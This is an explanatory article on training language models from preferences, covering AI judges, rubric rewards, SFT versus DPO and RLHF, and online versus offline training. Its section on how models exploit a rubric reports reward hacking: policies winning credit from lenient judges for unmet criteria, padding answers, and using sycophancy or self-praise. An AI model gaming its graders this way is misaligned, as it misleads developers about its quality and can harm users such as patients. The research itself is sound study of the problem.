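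Earlier studies that Lambert cites found AI judges to be inconsistent and to favour their own answers. The order of the answers can also affect the judge's choice. For example, a judge that picks the first answer 40% of the time regardless of content, and is otherwise right 90% of the time, picks the better answer in 94% of pairs when it comes first but only 54% when it comes second. Shuffling the order turns this bias into noise, and showing each pair in both orders exposes it. Neither method works against a preference for long answers or for the judge's own style, because an answer's length and style are the same in either position.

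### From criteria to a score

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a formula gives a total of 780 mEq (a unit for dissolved salts), but the prudent first dose is about 150 mEq because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous.

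The rubric has seven criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that an answer meets:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Imagine one answer that calculates 780 mEq and recommends all of it without a warning, and another that recommends 150 and explains the danger but skips the calculation:

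| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Partial dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says that the blood values call for caution | 0.3 | No | No |
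| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | **5.3** | **1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32** | **2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49** |

The safe answer scores higher, but a lenient judge could nearly close the gap. If the judge credited the dangerous answer for showing the calculation and overlooked the second half of that criterion, that answer's score would rise to 0.45.

In another version the judge reads all the criteria and gives one overall mark from 1 to 10. This did better than the fixed formula overall. Gunjal and colleagues compared it with other ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria by doctors:

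| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge gives a mark with no guidance | 23.9% |
| AI judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement over an unguided judge came from giving the judge a reference answer, even without a rubric. The paper claims that its weakest rubric method significantly beats the judge with a reference, but the difference in the table is 0.3 points. Such small differences mean little, because what appears to be the same set-up as the last row scored 37.2% in another of the paper's comparisons. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and evaluation, so a model that had learned to produce answers GPT-4o-mini rates highly would have scored well even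 if those answers were no better.

### Who writes the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write most of their rubrics, with 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. In the table, doctors' rubrics appear no better than AI-written ones based on a reference answer. AI-written rubrics remove the work of writing criteria, but the models relied on the reference answer to identify what mattered. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt worked less well than writing a rubric for each one.

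Two people writing a rubric might choose different weights, but that would have made little difference in this experiment. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the AI-written pitfalls were too vague, because writing a good one requires anticipating the mistakes a model will make.

Raters can still disagree when they share a rubric. For *Exposía* (2026), two instructors graded students' research proposals on the same 36 criteria and agreed least on content, such as the motivation and methodology. Rubric writers could well agree even less on which criteria to write, because they also have to decide what to leave out.

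### How models exploit a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between a judge that misapplies the rubric and a rubric that omits something important. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on medical and scientific prompts with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then marked the same answers. The panel's members scored 79% to 81% against human experts on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally. The paper compares this to agreement between human graders on similar tasks.

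Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Wrongly granting credit is more harmful than wrongly refusing it, which slows learning, because the policy learns to repeat whatever earned the credit.

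In a third of the cases, the criterion required several things and the judge accepted an answer that lacked one of them, as in the lenient reading of the bicarbonate rubric. In another fifth, the judge accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions.

A strong judge cannot fix an incomplete rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of the medical prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

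The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on verified correctness or on leaving something out. It is much easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it can mislead or ramble. After training, answers met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, but the share they met in the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. With these weights, the gain adds about 13 points to the rubric score and the decline subtracts only 0.2.

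No person ranked these answers, so the result depends on how the three AI models judged quality. They also rated conciseness separately, which may have made them stricter about length. But AI judges more often err in favour of long answers, so their usual bias does not explain why they preferred the untrained model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy and self-praise alongside excessive length as ways policies get higher scores from AI judges.

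Developers use weak judges partly because they are cheaper. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the stronger judge cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, too much to score every answer during training. To compensate, the researchers leave out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick raises the score every time. The judge scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

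Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's late-training score for an 8-billion-parameter model from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical prompts and from 50.4% to 57.4% on scientific ones. The weak judge's score was still 38 points too high on the medical prompts, compared with 40 with all the criteria. For the smallest model, dropping half the criteria did not change the medical score. Dropping criteria also cannot add ones that the rubric's author forgot.

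Mahmoud and colleagues instead offer a warning signal that takes little compute. They have the policy write answers given the rubric, then measure how much less probable the same answers become without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak judge's score kept rising and so didn't indicate when to stop training.

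### Automatic checks

For a mathematics problem with a known answer $a^*$, the reward can be as simple as

$$R(a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For code, a program grades the answer by running it against a set of tests. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this kind of verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion. The same answer gets the same reward every time, regardless of its tone, so rater disagreement disappears.

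However, an automatic check that only marks answers right or wrong provides little information. If a policy solves a problem one time in a hundred, a batch of 16 attempts contains no correct answer 85% of the time, and all the attempts then get the same reward. The reward also doesn't depend on how the policy reached the answer, so a lucky guess gets as much as a sound argument. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that adds criteria to penalise false reasoning steps that a right-or-wrong reward would accept.

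An automatic check covers only what its author thought to test. Suppose a program should return the absolute value of a number, and the tests use only 3 and 0 as inputs. A program that returns its input unchanged passes both tests but fails on every negative number. Training makes such programs more common if they are easier to find than correct ones. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about goldfish in which every sentence starts with g. A developer can build preference pairs automatically by choosing poems that follow this rule over poems that don't, but the word "Goldfish." repeated ten times also follows the rule.

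More thorough tests would catch the faulty program, but no test suite covers the quality of the poem. There is also no automatic check for tact, humour, a sensible amount of detail, or whether advice suits the person who asked for it, all of which the user panicking about a presentation needs. Even in mathematics, a long proof in ordinary prose has no final answer to compare with a known one.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tried to extend the idea to such cases. The policy writes out its reasoning $z$ for a prompt $p$, and the reward is how probable the reference answer then becomes. Plain probability fails for long answers. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-23}$, too small to guide training. The logarithm of that number is −53, which is usable, so they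 also tested

$$R(z)=\log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid p,z)$$

This method matched or beat the right-or-wrong reward on mathematics with short answers. It did only about as well as SFT on prose proofs and open-ended requests, and the policy's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing. The method treats one reference answer as the target, so a different answer of equal quality gets a lower reward.

Judging answers by correctness alone can mislead, even when a correct answer exists. Yu and colleagues built preference pairs for a model that answers questions about images, sorting its answers either by whether the final result was right or by a rubric. Training with DPO on the correctness-based pairs lowered the model's average score on three benchmarks from 81.1 to 75.8, while training on the rubric-based pairs raised it to 82.7. The survey also cites a study in which combining verifiable rewards for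 closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

### Is human preference data becoming unnecessary?

A developer can now train a capable model without collecting any human comparisons, and Lambert reports that many new projects do. AI labels are far cheaper than human ones, and early studies claimed that they could fully replace them, especially for chat. Gunjal and colleagues found that doctors did not write better rubrics than an AI given a reference answer. For correctness in mathematics and code, automatic checks work better than people comparing answers by eye.

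The evidence for replacing human raters comes mostly from settings where people had already supplied the standard. Doctors wrote HealthBench's scoring criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues validated their panel against experts' marks, and people wrote the constitution. Today's AI judges have usually been through preference learning, so a project that uses one may be relying indirectly on human judgements that another company paid for. Lambert says that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although outsiders don't know how much of it goes into their latest models.

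He also describes newer studies in which the best results came from sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to an AI. This fits the finding that AI judges match people best where people agree with one another. Dividing the work this way also leaves human raters with the comparisons they are least likely to judge consistently.

Replacing human labels with written principles does not avoid that problem. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that constitutions and AI judges rest on the same assumption as RLHF, that a human judgement measures something stable. If people would change their minds about an answer a week later, an AI judge that perfectly reproduces their first verdict costs less than asking them, but the verdict is no more stable.

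## What does preference learning add to a supervised fine-tuned model?

Developers usually apply preference learning to a model that has already been through SFT, though they could instead spend the money on more and better example answers. People give four main reasons for not relying on SFT alone. Judging an answer is easier than writing one. SFT trains the model to imitate its examples, including their flaws. The SFT loss has no term for bad answers. And because the model usually didn't write the examples, training on them may do little to correct its own mistakes.

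### One pair and three possible answers

SFT and DPO can lead to very different models even when they train on the same data. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, show this with a prompt that has only three possible answers. The training data contain a single preference pair, and the third answer is not in it. The last two columns apply the loss formulas for SFT and DPO to their probabilities:

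| Policy | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Answer outside the pair | SFT loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 20% | 50% | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| SFT optimum | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| A DPO optimum | 20% | 0% | 80% | 1.61 | 0 |

The SFT loss reaches zero only if the model always gives the chosen answer. The DPO loss depends only on how the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's compares with the same ratio in the reference model, so it reaches zero once the rejected answer's probability does. The policy in the last row gives the chosen answer less often than the reference model did, and 80% of the time it gives an answer that no rater has judged. This policy and the SFT optimum both have a DPO loss of zero, so the loss favours neither.

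Real labels are rarely so one-sided. If 73% of raters prefer the first answer to the second, the DPO loss at $\beta=1$ is lowest when the policy gives the first about 4.1 times as often as the second, and the third answer can still have any share. In RLHF, the third answer's share depends on its reward model score. If the three answers score 1, 0 and 0, the best policy gives them 54%, 13% and 33% of the time. If the third scores 2 instead, the shares are 17%, 4% and 78%. The reward model extrapolates the third answer's score from other comparisons, so that score may be wrong.

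Whether a policy should move towards the third answer depends on the task. If the chosen answer is a program that passes every test, the third answer can't be more correct. But if the chosen answer is only the fastest program written so far, the third answer may be faster. Yin and colleagues therefore expect SFT to be enough when a best answer can be verified, and DPO to help when it can't. They describe DPO as exploring better solutions, but this overstates what it does, because DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't generate new answers and evaluate them.

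Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that the two methods are more alike than this example suggests. Averaged over the example answers, the score that DPO gives an answer is

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term doesn't depend on the policy, so raising this average is the same as doing SFT. On this view, SFT also learns a reward, but only from good answers, and DPO adds the comparison with a bad one. The full derivation relies on a formula that holds only for rewards within a fixed range, but these scores have no such limit.

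### Does the extra stage improve the answers?

Early results strongly favoured the extra stage. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score summaries of Reddit posts from 1 to 7. Summaries by a 6.7-billion-parameter model got the top score 45% of the time after RLHF, compared with 20% for an SFT model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries that SFT had imitated. In a separate test, raters chose between each model's summaries and the human-written ones. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between the two models' win rates.

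Ouyang and colleagues report that raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the SFT baseline 73.4% of the time. The baseline in their main comparison was the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, the largest they trained, so InstructGPT's advantage did not come from being larger.

In both studies, the RLHF models were also trained on more human data than the supervised models. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons in addition to the example summaries. Their results show that the comparisons helped, but don't show whether spending the same money on better examples would have helped less.

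Yin and colleagues' results for code are much less favourable. They used six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and, for each of several goals, paired a better solution to a programming problem with a worse one. SFT trained on the better solutions, and DPO then trained on the pairs. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

| Goal | Measure | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Models that improved |
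|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Problems solved in five attempts | 16.9% | 16.0% | 0 of 6 |
| Security | Secure answers on a separate benchmark | 86.8% | 87.0% | 3 of 6 |
| Clean structure | Working programs with no warning signs of poor structure | 93.4% | 92.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Efficiency | Working programs faster than a baseline solution | 83.6% | 86.2% | 5 of 6 |
| Simplicity | Working programs simpler than a baseline solution | 97.8% | 98.1% | 3 of 6 |

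DPO helped most with efficiency, as Yin and colleagues predicted, but the gain is fragile. The largest improvement, from 85.7% to 93.8%, came from a model that found an efficient solution to only 14 of the 500 test problems. The measure also leaves out programs that don't work. The share of all problems for which the models found a correct and efficient program fell from 12.8% to 12.5%.

This experiment is a good test of one reason for preference learning, which is that the model sees bad answers marked as bad. SFT had already used the chosen solutions, so the rejected ones were the only new data in DPO, and they helped little. The experiment provides little evidence about training on a model's own answers, because the solutions came from people and from other models, most of them larger.

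General chat results also depend on the preference data. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on rater reliability, DPO raised Llama-3-8B's Arena-Hard win rate with MultiPref but lowered it slightly with HelpSteer2.

### The limits of copying examples

Stiennon and colleagues give three reasons why imitation falls short, two of which concern the SFT loss. The loss measures only how much probability the model gives to the example's words, so it doesn't distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless choice between synonyms. It also trains the model to imitate every example, including the poor ones. If 30% of the examples are poor, a model that imitates them perfectly will write poor answers 30% of the time.

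Training on comparisons can make a model's outputs better than the examples it was fine-tuned on. After adjusting for length, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. A model that imitated the human-written summaries perfectly would be preferred only half the time. Better examples would also improve the results of SFT, but choosing them requires much the same judgement as comparing outputs.

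Their third reason is that SFT trains the model to predict each token of an example from the correct tokens before it, but when the model writes its own answer, it continues from whatever it has already written, including mistakes. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the text outside what the examples cover, a 48-token summary has a 38% chance of doing so at some point.

Training on the model's own answers shows it the situations that follow its mistakes. In robotics, the system usually benefits by learning to recover from its errors. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that this carries over directly to language models, because a model normally can't delete a word it has written. It could still learn to avoid making the mistake.

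Swamy and colleagues also prove that a model's own answers don't help by themselves. They analyse a simplified version of SPIN, a method that takes a human example as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. On average, the own answers contribute

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

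where $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which training would move the parameters. The probabilities always add up to one, so pushing down every answer in proportion to how often it appears changes nothing, and what remains is ordinary SFT. For the model's own answers to help in this setting, something has to tell the good ones from the bad ones.

### Offline and online training

Standard DPO is offline, because its pairs are fixed before training. In online preference learning, the policy generates new answers during training and a person or a reward model evaluates them, as in the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF.

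Raheja and Pochhi's survey describes a result by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO can reach the best policy only if the data cover the answers that any policy might give. Online methods need data that cover only the answers the best policy would give. The example with three answers shows why. Offline DPO has no evidence about the third answer, so nothing stops it from drifting towards that answer. An online method would start by sampling the third answer half the time, and a low score would make the model less likely to give it.

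If people judge the new answers, the developer learns something new about what people want. In much of RLHF, however, a reward model trained on the old comparisons scores them instead, so the source of any improvement is less obvious.

Online methods train a policy on sampled answers scored by a reward model, while offline methods train it directly on raters' comparisons. Swamy and colleagues try to explain why online methods beat offline ones in the academic and industry studies they cite. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. A reward model therefore contains no more information about raters' preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and using it to score sampled answers adds no human judgements. By this reasoning, offline methods should work at least as well.

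### When the two routes lead to the same policy

They make the puzzle sharper with a proof. Every policy implies a score for each answer, the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer:

$$r_\pi(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose the available reward models are exactly the scores that some available policy implies. A developer who fits a policy directly to the comparisons gets some best-fitting policy $\hat\pi$. Fitting a reward model means minimising the same loss over the same set of scores, so it gives $\log\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest score. In the simplest version of the proof, a bonus for variety, the entropy $\mathrm{H}(\pi)$, replaces the penalty for leaving the reference model:

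$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\mathrm{H}(\pi)=-\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

The right-hand side is highest, at zero, when $\pi=\hat\pi$. The two-stage route ends at the policy that direct training had already found.

Swamy and colleagues prove the same for DPO and RLHF with a reference model, as long as the policy can represent the solutions. The earlier example, in which RLHF and DPO both produced a model that gives the warm answer 73% of the time, is a simple case. The proofs assume that training finds the exact optimum.

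### The summarisation experiments

In practice the two routes gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The policies and reward models started from the same SFT model and trained on the same comparisons. The researchers used DPO with the same settings for both the offline and the online policy, so the results could not reflect a difference between DPO and PPO.

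The offline policy trained on the human pairs. To make pairs for the online policy, the researchers sampled 25 summaries of each post from the current policy, scored them with the reward model, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. They did this in one large batch instead of sampling continuously. GPT-4o then judged the trained models' summaries of 600 other posts.

Online training did better than offline training, by 10 to 12 percentage points in one set of runs. It also improved a policy that had already been trained with offline DPO, with no new human labels. The reward model had evidently learned something from the comparisons that the policy had not, even though both were trained on the same ones.

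Swamy and colleagues consider five explanations from earlier work and their own discussions, and find each of them incomplete:

| Explanation | Why they find it incomplete |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers are more useful to train on | The labels still come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons |
| Offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model | Both versions used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
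| Online training is an easier search problem | The optimiser was the same, and nearly tripling the number of prompts barely raised the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved the offline-DPO policy when all the pairs came from the SFT model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They were also better on familiar answers, which needs an explanation too |

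They tested the third explanation because extra data can make a problem easier to solve without adding information, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier even if the original clues already determine the answer. Adding more of the policy's own summaries did not make the problem easier.

To test the last explanation, they compared ordinary reward models with the scores implied by a policy's probabilities. Ordinary reward models predicted held-out human choices best, followed by scores from a policy trained without a reference model, and then DPO's implied scores. The order was the same when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries.

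The experiment with pairs from the SFT model is a bigger problem for Swamy and colleagues' argument than they acknowledge. Online training that started from the SFT model only roughly matched offline DPO, even though it could choose the best and worst of 25 summaries. The gap from that starting point had closed once the offline pairs were on-policy too. This suggests that it matters where the answers came from, even if other factors also matter.

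### A judge can be simpler than a writer

They favour the explanation that a good judge is often simpler than a good writer. In their example of a maze, you can check a route just by seeing that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but to produce one you need to know which way to turn at every point. Computer scientists call this difference a generation–verification gap.

A similar problem arises for language models because they write one token at a time. A reward model scores the whole answer, but a policy has to choose its first word according to everything that could follow. Suppose there are only four answers, all equally likely under the reference model. Two begin with "Practise" and score 2 and 0, and two begin with "Relax" and score 1 each. The average score is 1 for either first word, but at $\beta=1$ the best policy begins with "Practise" about 61% of the time.

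$$\frac{e^2+e^0}{(e^2+e^0)+(e^1+e^1)}=61\%$$

of the time, because one of the answers it leads to is especially good. To get this right for long answers, the policy has to learn the combined value of an enormous number of possible continuations.

Neural networks often need less data to learn simple functions than complicated ones. Swamy and colleagues argue that reward-model training therefore finds a fairly simple judge, and that reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best according to some simple judge. Offline DPO searches all policies, most of which aren't best according to any simple judge. Swamy and colleagues prove, again under idealised conditions, that direct training restricted to the smaller set of policies would give the same policy as RLHF. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction except by training the reward model first.

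If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should be enough. When Swamy and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, models much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as models of the same size, and larger ones brought no clear benefit. This evidence is indirect because it shows that a small model can judge summaries, but not how much harder it is to write them.

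They also predicted that online training would lose its advantage on tasks where judging is about as hard as writing, and tried two:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so few words there is almost nothing to plan, so a policy is hardly more complicated than a judge. Online training improved on offline DPO by only about one percentage point.
- **Matching a reference summary.** Here the reward was ROUGE-L, the measure of shared wording. A judge has to know the reference summary, and a writer who knows it can simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

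Both predictions came true, but the results also have other possible explanations. Very short summaries leave less room for any method to do better. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to score summaries without seeing the reference, so its scores may have been inaccurate.

The experiments also concern what models can learn, not what people can do. A separate argument for preference learning is that people judge answers better than they write them. In support of this, people could recognise a backflip but not specify one, and raters preferred RLHF summaries to human-written ones. But Reddit users had written the human summaries for their own posts, so that result does not show that the raters could recognise better summaries than they could write.

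### Another account of the gap

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, explain the difference between RLHF and DPO by what each model is able to represent. They first suppose that there are unlimited comparisons and that training works perfectly:

| | Reward model can represent raters' preferences | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
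| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

If the reward model is accurate but the policy is limited, RLHF finds the best policy within those limits. DPO finds the one that best reproduces the raters' choices, which may be a different policy. If the reward model is limited but the policy is flexible, RLHF passes the reward model's errors on to the policy, while DPO avoids them. If the reward model and the policy are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, which is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' proofs.

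Shi and colleagues find that the reward model has a further advantage when comparisons are scarce. Suppose an answer has $d$ features but raters care about only $k$ of them. With $n$ comparisons, they prove for a simple case that a reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, while the error of DPO's implied scores shrinks no faster than $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, $k\log d$ is about 345, compared with 1,000 for $d$, ignoring constant factors. DPO can't benefit from having so few relevant features because a policy's choice of each word depends on both the reward for that word and the value of everything that might follow it, so features that raters ignore still affect the choice.

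The proof covers only two-token answers. It also depends on a method of finding the relevant features that is generally too slow for large problems. The guarantee for a faster method is weaker and does not establish an advantage over DPO at the sample sizes for which the paper's limit on DPO holds.

Experiments on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) with a public safety dataset tested the main predictions. RLHF beat online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen and the reward model was accurate, while online DPO won when the policy was fully trained but the reward model was weak. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implied scores did, particularly with fewer comparisons.

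Shi and colleagues also cite the Pythia experiments as evidence that online DPO adds little when the policy is limited, whereas Swamy and colleagues report clear improvements from it. The confusion is partly because the two groups use "online DPO" differently. In Shi and colleagues' theory, online DPO gets true preference labels for the new answers, but in the Pythia experiments a learned reward model provided those labels, which makes the procedure closer to what Shi and colleagues call RLHF.

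### What would count against each account

Both groups think that the policy has something more complicated to learn than the reward model does. Swamy and colleagues predict that the online advantage would disappear with unlimited comparisons, because enough data would teach the policy what to do in every situation. On Shi and colleagues' account, the advantage could remain if the policy is too limited. An advantage that persisted after further comparisons had stopped helping either method would therefore count against Swamy and colleagues' prediction. Their experiments don't settle this, because the gap stayed about the same as they increased the data up to the full dataset.

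Swamy and colleagues also expect a larger gap on tasks that need long-range planning, such as those given to AI agents. Their explanation would be in doubt if online training had no advantage on long tasks that are clearly easier to check than to do, or a large advantage where checking is as hard as doing. To test this fairly, researchers would have to measure how hard judging and writing are before comparing the training methods. Otherwise they could explain away a missing advantage by saying the task had no generation–verification gap.

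Experiments can test whether Shi and colleagues' proofs describe real language models, though they can't refute the proofs themselves. The theory would be less plausible if DPO regularly matched RLHF when the reward model was accurate and the policy deliberately limited, or if learning DPO's implied scores took no more comparisons than training a reward model. The theory is hardest to test when the reward model and the policy both fall short, as is probably true of most real models, because it then allows either method to perform better. Shi and colleagues point to larger studies in which RLHF did better with a good reward model and DPO did better with a weak one, but they classified the reward models as good or weak after the results were known.

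## How much supervised fine-tuning is needed first, and which preference data work best?

Preference learning usually starts from an SFT model because that model produces answers worth comparing and serves as the reference model, which makes answers it rarely gives hard to learn.

According to the formula for the best policy, the starting model can matter a lot. Suppose answers to a maths problem that show their steps earn a reward 1 point higher than the rest, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If a pretrained model shows its steps once in a million answers, the best policy shows them only 2% of the time. If SFT first raises that share to 10%, the best policy shows them more than 99.9% of the time.

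### Dividing a fixed budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a fixed amount of data between example answers and preference pairs. They did over 1,000 training runs, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. At each budget, they used all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of the data for SFT and the rest for DPO. The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school maths problems.

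Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more examples, performance tended to rise with the share of preference data, as long as some examples were still used for SFT. The pattern was similar with KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad.

On three of the tasks, training on 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT worked as well as training on 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. The smaller set contained 1,250 example answers and 3,750 preference pairs, while the larger set had more of both, with 15,000 example answers and 5,000 pairs. Either the extra example answers had stopped helping, or the additional SFT cancelled out the benefit of the extra pairs.

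These budgets assume that an example answer and a preference pair cost the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce maths data, an example answer cost 0.23 cents and a preference label 0.11 cents, a ratio of about 2:1. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for an example answer and $0.67 for a preference label. They describe this as a ratio between 2:1 and 1:1, but the figures give 0.75:1 to 1.5:1, so the example answer could be cheaper. They also simulated ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. After some initial SFT, preference data was still the better buy unless the budget was small or an example answer cost much less than a label.

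The study has several limits. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. They used fixed preference data, with no reward model and no new answers generated during training. GPT-4o judged the summaries and the helpful answers. The researchers trained and tested each model on only one task, so the results don't show what happened to its other abilities.

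Raghavendra and colleagues never used a prompt in both stages, because early experiments showed that doing so reduced performance. This may help explain why Yin and colleagues got weak results for code when they ran SFT and DPO on the same pairs.

### The cold-start problem

Skipping SFT worked badly. When Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO directly on pretrained models, the smaller ones improved little or not at all on any task. The larger ones eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, but made only modest progress in maths. The researchers call this the cold-start problem. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO raised scores on tests such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by 15–20%.

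Reading 50 answers to GSM8K problems from each of several versions of Llama 3.1 8B showed what that small amount of SFT changed. The pretrained model often answered with only a word or phrase, even when told to write numbered steps in a set format. DPO on 10,000 pairs produced some step-by-step reasoning but did not teach the format or improve accuracy much. Replacing 1,000 of those pairs with example answers for SFT fixed the format, and accuracy rose substantially.

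Their explanation is that step-by-step answers are too far from what the pretrained model normally writes, so the DPO penalty discourages them. If this were the main obstacle, a smaller $\beta$ should help a lot. In the example with one step-by-step answer in a million, halving $\beta$ raises the best policy's share of step-by-step answers from 2% to more than 99%. But in the experiment, lowering $\beta$ improved maths scores only slightly.

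The preference pairs may be another obstacle. If the chosen and rejected answers both show their steps, comparing them gives no evidence that showing steps is better than giving only the final answer. SFT, by contrast, raises the probability of everything in an example, including its format.

The cold-start problem does not arise in every kind of training after pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's R1 work used reinforcement learning to improve a pretrained model's reasoning without SFT. That approach rewards correct answers that the model samples during training, which DPO on a fixed dataset cannot do.

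### When SFT goes too far

The amount of SFT a model gets depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, as well as the number of examples. Wang and colleagues, whose work on implicit rewards treats SFT as related to DPO, point out that the SFT loss has no term that keeps the model near its pretrained version.

They therefore tried a smaller learning rate for SFT and then ran DPO as usual on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In the best case, the win rate after DPO rose from 15.6% to 21.5%. Alternative SFT losses that keep an active penalty raised it by up to 4 percentage points. These tests covered only general instruction following, but they support the idea that SFT can make a model a worse starting point for DPO by moving it too far.

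### Pipelines without a separate SFT stage

*Thomson* is a family of models for legal, tax and journalistic work. Its developers left out the separate SFT stage because they found that SFT could quickly damage general abilities, even when the examples were varied and included general-purpose data. DPO did much less damage, so they used it to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

They did not abandon example answers, though. Their loss for each preference pair is

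$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\bar h(x,y_w)-\bar h(x,y_l)\big]\Big)+\alpha_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x,y_w)$$

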